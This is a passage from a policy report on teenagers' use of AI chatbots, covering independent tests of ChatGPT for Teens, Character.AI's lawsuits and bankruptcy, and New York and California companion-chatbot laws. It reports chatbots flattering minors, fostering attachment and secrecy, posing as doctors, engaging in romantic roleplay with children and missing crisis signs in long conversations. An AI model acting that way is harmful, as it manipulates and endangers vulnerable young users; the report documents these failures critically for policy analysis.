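In practice, the software may not be that cautious. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The accounts may have looked adult in other ways, such as when they were active, so the result doesn't show how often OpenAI misjudges real teenagers. But software that looks at conversation topics should be able to act on a user's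 statement that she is 13.

Even so, OpenAI is looking for minors who have lied about their age, which COPPA discouraged social networks from doing. Child-safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* wanted the company to be more open about how its safeguards work, and wanted extensive independent testing before anyone recommended the product to families.

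### What rivals do instead

Anthropic bars everyone under 18 from Claude. This means it doesn't have to design a product for teenagers, and it avoids implying to parents that a chatbot is suitable for their children. But the ban has the same weakness as Facebook's minimum age of 13. A 16-year-old who gets past it uses a product designed for adults, without parental alerts.

Google allows much younger users than OpenAI does. It offers one version of Gemini for children under 13 and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media rated them "High Risk" in *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) because both versions appeared to be the adult product with some safety features added.

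Meta revised its rules after its internal chatbot guidelines leaked in 2025. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Attorney General Murrill leads 44 states in demanding companies end predatory AI* reports that the guidelines had allowed Meta's chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The attorneys general jointly warned Meta and 11 other AI companies. The leak shows a danger in relying on dominant companies to set norms, since a private rule can affect millions of children without parents or officials knowing about it.

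Chatbot companies disagree on whether minors should use their products at all. OpenAI, Google and Meta accept that teenagers need different treatment from adults, but differ on what it should be. Even a rule against sexual content is not universal. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, often produced sexual and violent material and was poor at identifying users under 18.

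The Partnership on AI runs the main shared effort on suicide. It has produced a primer and held discussions between companies. These may help companies agree on what a good answer looks like, but they don't require any company to provide one.

### The case for copying the leaders

The 2025 study of adolescent emergencies that JCOTS cited is the best evidence that other companies should copy the leaders. Researchers presented 25 chatbots with simulated crises. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots.

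Some of this gap should be easy to close. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI later that year and found that, in short exchanges, they often gave scripted, appropriate answers to clear signs of trouble. A small company can copy a crisis message and a hotline number without a large research staff. A law could require every company to provide that level of care.

However, anyone with an account could already see how the general assistants responded, and many companion companies had still not matched them. A companion chatbot is supposed to stay in character, and a referral to a hotline interrupts the story. The study is therefore evidence that leading companies can develop better safeguards, but not that their rivals will adopt them voluntarily. It also compared different types of product at one point in time, so it can't show how much of the gap came from company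 policy.

The leaders' standard was too low for longer conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that the four assistants' performance "degraded dramatically" as conversations grew longer. The assistants missed hints that a teenager was in trouble and ended replies with questions that invited the user to continue. Common Sense Media judged all four unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. A law that required only a suitable answer to a single alarming message could therefore leave the more dangerous failures in longer conversations unaddressed.

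### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support the following month. Its Youth AI Safety Institute then tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of the teenage version. From July 13 to August 17, 2026, testers ran about 2,000 prompts on accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. They ran about 2,000 more between August 25 and September 28, after confirming that the accounts were using the new version.

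Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named professional or a general medical service. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to provide one in more than a quarter of those cases. The institute also requires at least 95% success on five especially severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three of them. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

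Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and its messages were about half as long as before, which makes them easier for a distressed teenager to read. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), it had also largely stopped ending replies with follow-up questions, but it still used other language that invited teenagers to keep chatting. It also still talked like a friend when a teenager treated it as a person.

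The institute tested parental alerts separately. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four fictional teenagers who talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and none triggered an alert.

The testers received four alerts during the main tests, which lasted weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. The institute concluded that alerts seemed to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager wrote.

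That explanation is plausible but unproven. The new accounts were all on the free plan, whereas the institute's examples of alerts came from a paid account. OpenAI also told the institute that accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work, and added this requirement to its help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, but others had been linked for longer. The requirement explains part of the result, but it also leaves a gap in the alerts that a parent would not have known about.

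The institute found that some mental health apps made for teenagers telephoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. ChatGPT serves far more people, so it might not be able to do the same. Still, a law that adopted OpenAI's system as the standard could hold back the specialist apps' better method. Faster alerts also carry a risk. One of the four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and contacting him might have put her in danger.

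The before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the failures themselves. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the Youth AI Safety Institute can't tell how much of any change came from the teenage version. The institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* says that the institute's funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates, but that it keeps editorial control. OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work.

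### How a promise becomes a legal duty

No general US law requires a company to offer a teenage version of its chatbot. But if a company advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers, state consumer-protection laws prohibit it from misleading the public about its safety. A state usually has to show that a claim was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them. It generally doesn't have to prove, as the Raines do, that ChatGPT contributed to a particular death. Courts can impose a penalty for each violation and order the company to change its conduct. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the verdict imposed $375 million in such penalties.

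On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the state also quotes a LinkedIn advertisement in which OpenAI assured parents that "always-on teen safety protections" were built into ChatGPT. Florida alleges that such assurances were false and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety as it prepared to go public.

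| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main legal basis | Notable claim or demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | Law on deceptive and unfair practices | OpenAI's safety marketing misled parents |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October 14 | Each state's consumer-protection law | OpenAI kept up a false appearance of safety |
| Texas | October 23 | Consumer-protection law and a law on children's online safety | Block minors, and have a court-appointed evaluator approve new models |
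| Oregon | November 17 | Law on unlawful trade practices | Stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion |

The eight October suits are in separate state courts but share lawyers and long identical passages. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through several public commitments. These include a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not keep, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. The states also cite whistleblowers' warnings as evidence that OpenAI knew about the dangers.

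A state will find it harder to enforce a rule against deception when a company promises less. OpenAI's announcement of the teenage version is more cautious than the advertisement in Florida's complaint. It describes safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content and alerts in "limited high-risk situations". Such wording is harder to prove false, even if parents expect much more from the product.

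Laws that impose duties regardless of what a company has promised avoid this problem. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska also sued under its age-appropriate design code, and Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Texas sued under its Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act. The Nebraska case could help show whether a code written mainly for social media can govern a chatbot.

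Officials may also have political reasons to sue. Seven of the eight October plaintiffs have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that the Texas attorney general was running for the US Senate with heavy support from Musk, whose Grok competes with ChatGPT. Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok. These possible motives don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to be wary of letting elected prosecutors alone decide which companies to pursue.

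### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lacked, that no system could be perfect, and that it would add more safeguards. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

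Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, questioned whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. If it doesn't, its figures will miss teenagers who registered as adults. An average also gives little information about the small number of teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours, who are probably the most at risk.

OpenAI has a stronger argument about timing. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that all the incidents in the October suits may date from before the launch of the teenage version, though the states doubt that the new version is any safer. Oregon's suit does address the new version. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports the state's allegations that teenagers can easily bypass the new version's safeguards and that it did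 not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The state also alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm the parental permission that its own rules require for users under 18. The institute's tests lend some support to the allegation about alerts, but no court has ruled on it.

OpenAI also asked the states for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry", much as Meta pressed its competitors to accept the terms of its settlement. The request may serve OpenAI's interests, since it has already paid to develop a teenage version and some smaller rivals have not. But an order against OpenAI alone would not protect teenagers who use companion chatbots, which performed far worse in the 2025 study.

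## Character.AI: voluntary limits, lawsuits and bankruptcy

Character.AI lets users invent a character, give it a personality and publish it for others to talk to. Former Google researchers founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021. The characters have included cartoon heroes, celebrities and self-described therapists. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state officials said the service had more than 20 million monthly users and, by March 2025, 21.6 million US accounts. Users had given an age under 18 on about one account in ten. Some of the other accounts presumably belonged to minors too.

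### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). She included Google because the founders had worked on similar technology there and Google had rehired them in August 2024 under a deal to license Character.AI's models.

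Around the time Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a pop-up that referred users to a suicide hotline when they mentioned self-harm, and a notice after an hour of use. In December 2024, families in Texas filed a second suit, and within days the company announced a separate model for under-18s. The timing suggests that the lawsuits at least sped up these changes, though the company may already have been working on them.

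### The 2025 ruling on speech and defective products

The defendants asked the federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss Garcia's case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would allow the claims. In May 2025, Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, so its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words even though no person wrote them. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Another court could reach a different conclusion after hearing fuller arguments.

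Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Under US product liability law, an injured person can often recover damages for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. But courts have generally refused to treat ideas, such as the contents of a book, as products. Conway allowed Garcia to sue over defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not over ideas or expressions within it. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as a component supplier.

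This distinction works well for age checks but poorly for simulated affection, which is both a design choice and expressed in words. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

### What the ban on open-ended chat did

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called these steps "more conservative than our peers". The description was fair, since OpenAI and Google still offered teenagers open-ended chat.

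An open-ended chat has no set topic or end, so it can become long, and safeguards tend to weaken in long chats. Teenagers could still use Character.AI's characters in more structured formats, mainly Stories, in which users pick characters and a premise and make choices as the plot unfolds.

The ban removed a feature from certain accounts but left the model unchanged, so it depended on identifying which accounts belonged to minors. The company combined users' stated ages with its own age-estimation software, and an outside identity-checking company could verify users whose age was in doubt. Any teenager the software misclassified as an adult could still use the full companion chatbot.

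Once Character.AI has identified a user as a teenager, its ban is easier to check than OpenAI's rules, because an inspector only has to see whether the account can open a chat. To measure how many minors the software missed, testers would have to register as adults and behave like teenagers, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT. No such independent test of Character.AI seems to have been published. State officials allege that users can get around the ban, but nobody outside the company appears to know how often they do.

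It is also hard to say which pressure led to the ban. Garcia's case was moving toward trial, and federal regulators were asking questions. In the same month, California enacted a law on companion chatbots and US senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company may have been responding to all of these.

### Settlements and two state cases

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and suits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. Jones notes that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October 2026. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, or whether the app was defective.

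Kentucky sued the company and its founders on January 8, alleging that the chatbot's human-like design and inadequate safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that the state accuses the company of failing to check ages or obtain parental consent, and of hiding its use of children's data to refine its model. Kentucky wants damages and a court order changing the company's practices. Unlike the families, a state can seek changes that protect every user within its borders.

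Pennsylvania relied on a much older kind of law, medical licensing. On May 1, its State Board of Medicine brought a case alleging that a Character.AI character had presented itself as a licensed medical doctor. Almost a year earlier, in June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had sent every state's attorney general and mental health licensing boards a similar complaint about characters that posed as clinicians, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025).

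Under licensing law, a state generally doesn't have to prove that an unlicensed practitioner injured anyone, which avoids the hardest problem in the Setzer case. Licensing law also protects adults, whom the ban on open-ended chat didn't cover. But it applies only to characters that pose as licensed professionals, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that poses as a devoted girlfriend, even if its user becomes dependent on it.

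### The federal inquiry

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Character Technologies, Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children, enforced age limits, informed parents and made money from users' attention. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

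The inquiry does not seem to have produced a public report yet. That isn't unusual, since the FTC took almost four years to publish its findings from a similar study of social media and video services that it began in 2020. State officials and courts have therefore had to deal with Character.AI without the inquiry's findings. In November 2026, the states cited older FTC orders against other companies as federal precedents.

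### The bankruptcy and the 40 attorneys general

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a business keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company also cited potential liability from lawsuits. It told users in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, meaning that a buyer would take over the business without most of its old legal liabilities.

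Two days later, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice with the court. They wanted any buyer to know which problems it would have to fix, but they did not yet object to a sale. They said their investigations had found possible violations involving sexual and violent content, self-harm, weak age checks and misleading claims about safety. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds allegations that chatbots encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. The states had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy.

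The attorneys general argued against relying on the ban because it applied only to users whom the company correctly identified as minors, could be circumvented, and did not cover Stories. Above all, they objected that it was "voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also criticizes the limits as incomplete, reversible and voluntary.

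The first point applies to any rule that depends on age assurance, including a law. The objection to Stories is weaker without evidence that structured fiction harms teenagers in the way that open-ended chat may. The point about a purchaser is the strongest, because even if the ban worked perfectly, a new owner would have a financial reason to win teenagers back.

The states set nine conditions for a buyer, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. Their demands covered:

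- age assurance that does not rely only on a stated birth date, and restrictions on open-ended chat for minors
- crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human
- a privacy program, advertising opt-outs that work across devices, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale
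- no training on users' chats beyond what they or their parents had validly agreed to

Rijo's (2026) *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* reports that the standard sale contract the company circulated to bidders in November included none of the nine conditions.

### The sale of the platform and its chats

On November 14, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million in cash. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed agreement placed no limits on how the buyer could use or pass on users' information, and that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret.

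By then 42 attorneys general were involved, and in late November they formally objected. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains that the chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, which the company had linked to users' profiles and, for flagged users, to risk scores. A crisis protocol can require a company to keep this kind of record, which could then be sold if the company fails.

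The states pointed to the privacy policy, which said the company did "not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny contends that the bankruptcy safeguard the states had cited depends on a promise to keep data out of a sale of the business, and that the policy made no such promise. The court still ordered a review by a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge but cannot block a sale.

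After an auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand and models with a higher bid. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the total value at more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and identifies the backer as the investment fund Octave Fund I. Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

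In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This improves on the terms the states had objected to. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. The states had warned that it had probably recorded many children as adults, and those children's chats would go to the buyer with everyone else's.

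Deleting chats also leaves intact the models trained on them. Jones wants the court to halt the sale of the models until it knows what data went into them, and notes that the FTC has made companies destroy models. In 2022, the FTC ordered WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete data that a children's app had improperly collected, along with any models built from it. Destroying the models would be a severe remedy for Character.AI, since they are a large part of what the buyer is paying for.

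### Lawsuits as a way of setting standards

Litigation can change a company's behavior faster than legislation usually does. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors 13 months after Garcia sued, without a verdict or court order. The prospect of a trial probably changed the company's behavior more than Europe's voluntary principles had changed that of social networks.

But the ban took effect 21 months after Setzer died, and a lawsuit of this kind cannot begin until someone has been hurt. Such lawsuits also work best for harms that a family can recognize and a lawyer can trace to the chatbot. A teenager who slowly drops her friends for a chatbot is also harmed, but her parents are unlikely to sue and would struggle to prove the cause if they did.

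The settlements resolved the families' cases without years of further litigation, and the families had no obligation to set a standard for anyone else. But the public is worse off because other companies still don't know which safeguards a jury would have considered adequate. Later plaintiffs can rely mainly on Conway's ruling, which establishes only that such a claim can go forward.

Character.AI's bankruptcy halts most private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue to enforce consumer-protection laws, but they have to wait with other creditors for any money. The two winning bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts, so a state could not collect most of a penalty as large as the one New Mexico won against Meta.

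| Source of a limit on minors' use | Does it bind a buyer? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy, such as the ban | No, unless the buyer agrees to it | Nobody directly, though a state can sue over false advertising |
| Private settlement with a family | Usually not, after a sale free of claims | The family |
| Condition in the court's sale order | Yes | The bankruptcy court |
| State law on chatbots | Yes, if the buyer's service is covered | Whomever the law names |

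The evidence doesn't show that Character.AI's ban on minors, the strictest rule in the industry, ruined the company. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed development costs, and minors held only about a tenth of its accounts, based on the ages users gave. Still, its collapse gives larger rivals little reason to copy the ban.

Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, but that promise is voluntary, as Character.AI's own commitment was. In their November objection, the attorneys general told the court that any new owner would need to have the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require, even if the sale contract omits them.

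## The first state companion-chatbot laws

When the attorneys general invoked companion-chatbot laws in Character.AI's bankruptcy, the oldest of those laws had been in force for about a year. New York passed it in 2025 as part of the state budget, and it took effect on November 5. According to the public radio station WSHU (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul presented it as a response to lonely young people turning to AI for friendship. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

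### What New York and California require

Both laws rely on crisis protocols and reminders that the chatbot isn't human. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection nonprofit, describes how the laws differ in their coverage, their treatment of minors and who can sue.

| | New York's 2025 law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
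| Chatbots covered | Those designed to simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue | Those that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations |
| Main exemptions | Customer service, internal business tools, and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help | Customer service, internal business tools, smart speakers, and video game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex |
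| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | Procedures to prevent content about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, published on the company's website |
| Reminders | For all users, at the start and every three hours | For anyone who might mistake the chatbot for a person; for known minors, also every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
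| Reporting | None | Yearly, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Injured users, who can seek at least $1,000, a court order and legal fees |

New York's fines help pay for a statewide suicide prevention network, according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. California's private right of action is probably a bigger threat to companies, because families can sue without waiting for an official to act.

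Neither state requires crisis protocols to meet a set success rate. California requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting suicidal thoughts, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't specify which methods qualify. The Forum also warns that companies may have to analyze and keep sensitive conversations to comply. Character.AI's bankruptcy has since shown that such records can end up for sale.

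### How the laws apply to a suicidal 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general-purpose assistant for homework and one night tells it that she is thinking about suicide.

In New York, her protection depends on how the company designed and marketed the assistant. If it remembers earlier conversations and asks how she has been feeling, it starts to resemble a companion. But the company could argue that it designed the product for research and technical help, which the law exempts. If the law applies, the company must make reasonable efforts to notice what she has said and refer her to a crisis service, whatever age she gave when she signed up. Her parents can't sue under this law if the company fails.

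California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concluded that the bill could cover even chatbots that mainly serve a business purpose. If SB 243 covers the assistant, the company must follow its published protocol and include any referral in its yearly count.

A user gets California's three-hour reminder only if the company knows she is a minor. If she registered as a 19-year-old and later mentioned being in tenth grade, the company could argue that it didn't know her real age, as social networks could under COPPA. If the company ignored its crisis duties and she was harmed as a result, she or her parents could sue. They would have a weaker case if the company followed its protocol but the protocol failed to detect the crisis.

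Neither law requires the company to alert her parents.

### How SB 243 lost its audits and its supporters

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced a considerably stronger bill in early 2025. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed it, partly because it would restrict engagement tactics that harm minors. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill then required companies to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. It also required regular outside audits with a public summary, and a count of how often either the user or the chatbot raised suicidal thoughts. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed the bill.

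Legislators removed the audits and the limit on rewards before the bill became law. JCOTS attributes substantial changes, including the exemptions for smart speakers and video games, to requests from industry representatives. Legislators also narrowed the reporting duty, so companies must report how often they referred users to a crisis service but not how often their chatbots brought up suicide.

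The bill lost much of its remaining support from advocates because of amendments made on September 4. Three days later, Tech Oversight (2025), a group that campaigns for technology regulation, withdrew its backing in a letter to Padilla. It objected to reduced notifications and possible limits on legal redress, and said the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection". California's pediatricians' association also withdrew its support, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that CCIA switched to supporting the amended bill because it would protect children without "an overbroad ban on AI products".

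Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight backed a rival bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behavior. When Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, warning that it could amount to a total ban.

The industry's change of position is one sign of entrenchment, since the leading assistants already referred most users in obvious crisis to help and the final law required little more of them. But injured users kept the right to sue, which trade groups usually resist.

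### What other states copied

JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. California and New York have each enacted another since then, bringing the year's total to at least 18. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* counts only 12 states with consumer chatbot safety laws as of July, probably because it uses a narrower definition.

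According to JCOTS, lawmakers in Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington modeled proposals on California's SB 243. Most of the 2026 proposals combine regular reminders, crisis protocols, yearly reports and a long list of exemptions. JCOTS warns that the exemptions might exclude mainstream chatbots entirely, and that terms such as "reasonable efforts" remain vague because most states have no technical agency to clarify them. Most proposals also rely on attorneys general for enforcement, and their offices often lack staff. Fewer proposals therefore seem to have copied SB 243's private right of action than its exemptions.

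Still, states added to the weakened text. Many proposals bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and many limit manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors. California had dropped its own limit on rewards. JCOTS describes what the proposals had in common but doesn't report how much of each became law, so these additions may have been weakened as SB 243 was.

SB 243 was a weak first law, and it became the template within months, but it hasn't yet stopped any state from going further. California brought back independent audits in a second law in September 2026, and New York now bans some of the behavior that its first law only required companies to interrupt. But both states have determined advocates. In a state without them, a copy of SB 243 may last much longer, though it may also be better than what that state would otherwise have passed, if it had passed anything.

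### Do reminders help lonely users?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who supported the 2025 law, told Gothamist that a reminder interrupts the process of developing feelings for a chatbot. The theory is reasonable, but it assumes that people become attached partly because they forget they are talking to a chatbot.

Related research suggests otherwise. In the Stanford experiments, flattery worked just as well when people thought the reply came from an AI, and people in the interview study that JCOTS described grew intimate with chatbots they presumably knew were software. None of this research tested reminders on lonely people who had talked to the same character for months, but it suggests that reminding users they are talking to software will do little to weaken their attachment if they already know it.

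Many users will also never see California's three-hour reminder. OpenAI says teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Even the heaviest users, who most need protection, could miss the reminder if they talk for 40 minutes at a time, several times a day. Meta's settlement with the states requires a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. JCOTS recommends a permanent label on the screen and a break reminder for all users every two hours.

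Reminders could also do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because no human will judge them, and most of the young people in RAND's survey who sought emotional advice from one had told nobody. If a reminder appears while a lonely user is confiding, the user might take it as a rejection and leave before seeing a hotline number. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign lonely users to different kinds of reminder, then track their loneliness, chatbot use and contact with other people over several weeks.

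There is a better reason to suggest a break than to state that the chatbot isn't human. Safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so a user who stops and later starts a new conversation may get safer answers. Lawmakers who want to keep both messages could at least require companies to withhold them during a crisis and offer a way to reach a person instead.

### Whether companies comply

California's first yearly reports aren't due until July 2027. Until then, the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests of ChatGPT offer some indirect evidence. The institute ran them while both laws were in force, and ChatGPT often failed to provide a crisis resource when one was needed.

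These test results don't prove that OpenAI broke either law, since a company can make reasonable efforts and still fail often. But they show how little parents can learn from a published protocol. An auditor could have run similar tests every year under Padilla's original bill.

### New York's ban on flattering minors

New York's second law regulates what chatbots do in conversation. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill, S9051, in January 2026 after developing it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*). The Assembly approved it unanimously on June 5, days after the Senate passed it (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Hochul signed it on October 28 (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot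 behavior with kids*, 2026).

The official text of the version that passed, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. Companies may not offer them to minors, or to anyone whose age they haven't checked. The list includes:

- flattery or sycophancy
- suggesting that the chatbot is human, has feelings or has a personal relationship with the user
- personal opinions and emotional appeals
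- unprompted questions about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before
- promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating
- encouraging users to keep secrets, isolate themselves or avoid professional help

Legislators changed the bill considerably after January, as a comparison with New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) shows.

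| | As introduced | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Unlawful if the chatbot puts it above the user's safety | Unlawful in all cases |
| "I", "my" and "me" | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Who can sue | Injured users and the attorney general | The attorney general only |
| Self-harm after a chatbot encouraged it | Courts presume that the chatbot contributed, unless the company shows otherwise | No presumption |
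| Companies liable | Developers and operators | Operators |

The bill therefore became stricter about flattery but harder for families to enforce. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The law avoids the main weakness of COPPA because a company gains no advantage by not knowing a user's age. It defines a minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, but it also bars the company from offering the listed features to users whose age it hasn't checked. A company can accept a user's word that she is a minor, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

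The 15-year-old's homework assistant would almost certainly fall under this law, which covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. A tool for research or technical help is exempt only if it can't discuss anything else. The new law doesn't require a referral to a crisis service, though, and the 2025 law, which still does, may not cover her assistant.

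The limit on memory could even make her less safe. If she mentioned a suicide attempt last week, the chatbot apparently couldn't use that today, although past behavior is the best predictor of suicide. Legislators had good reason to stop chatbots from using a teenager's secrets to deepen her attachment. An exception for crisis detection would keep that protection while letting the chatbot use earlier warning signs.

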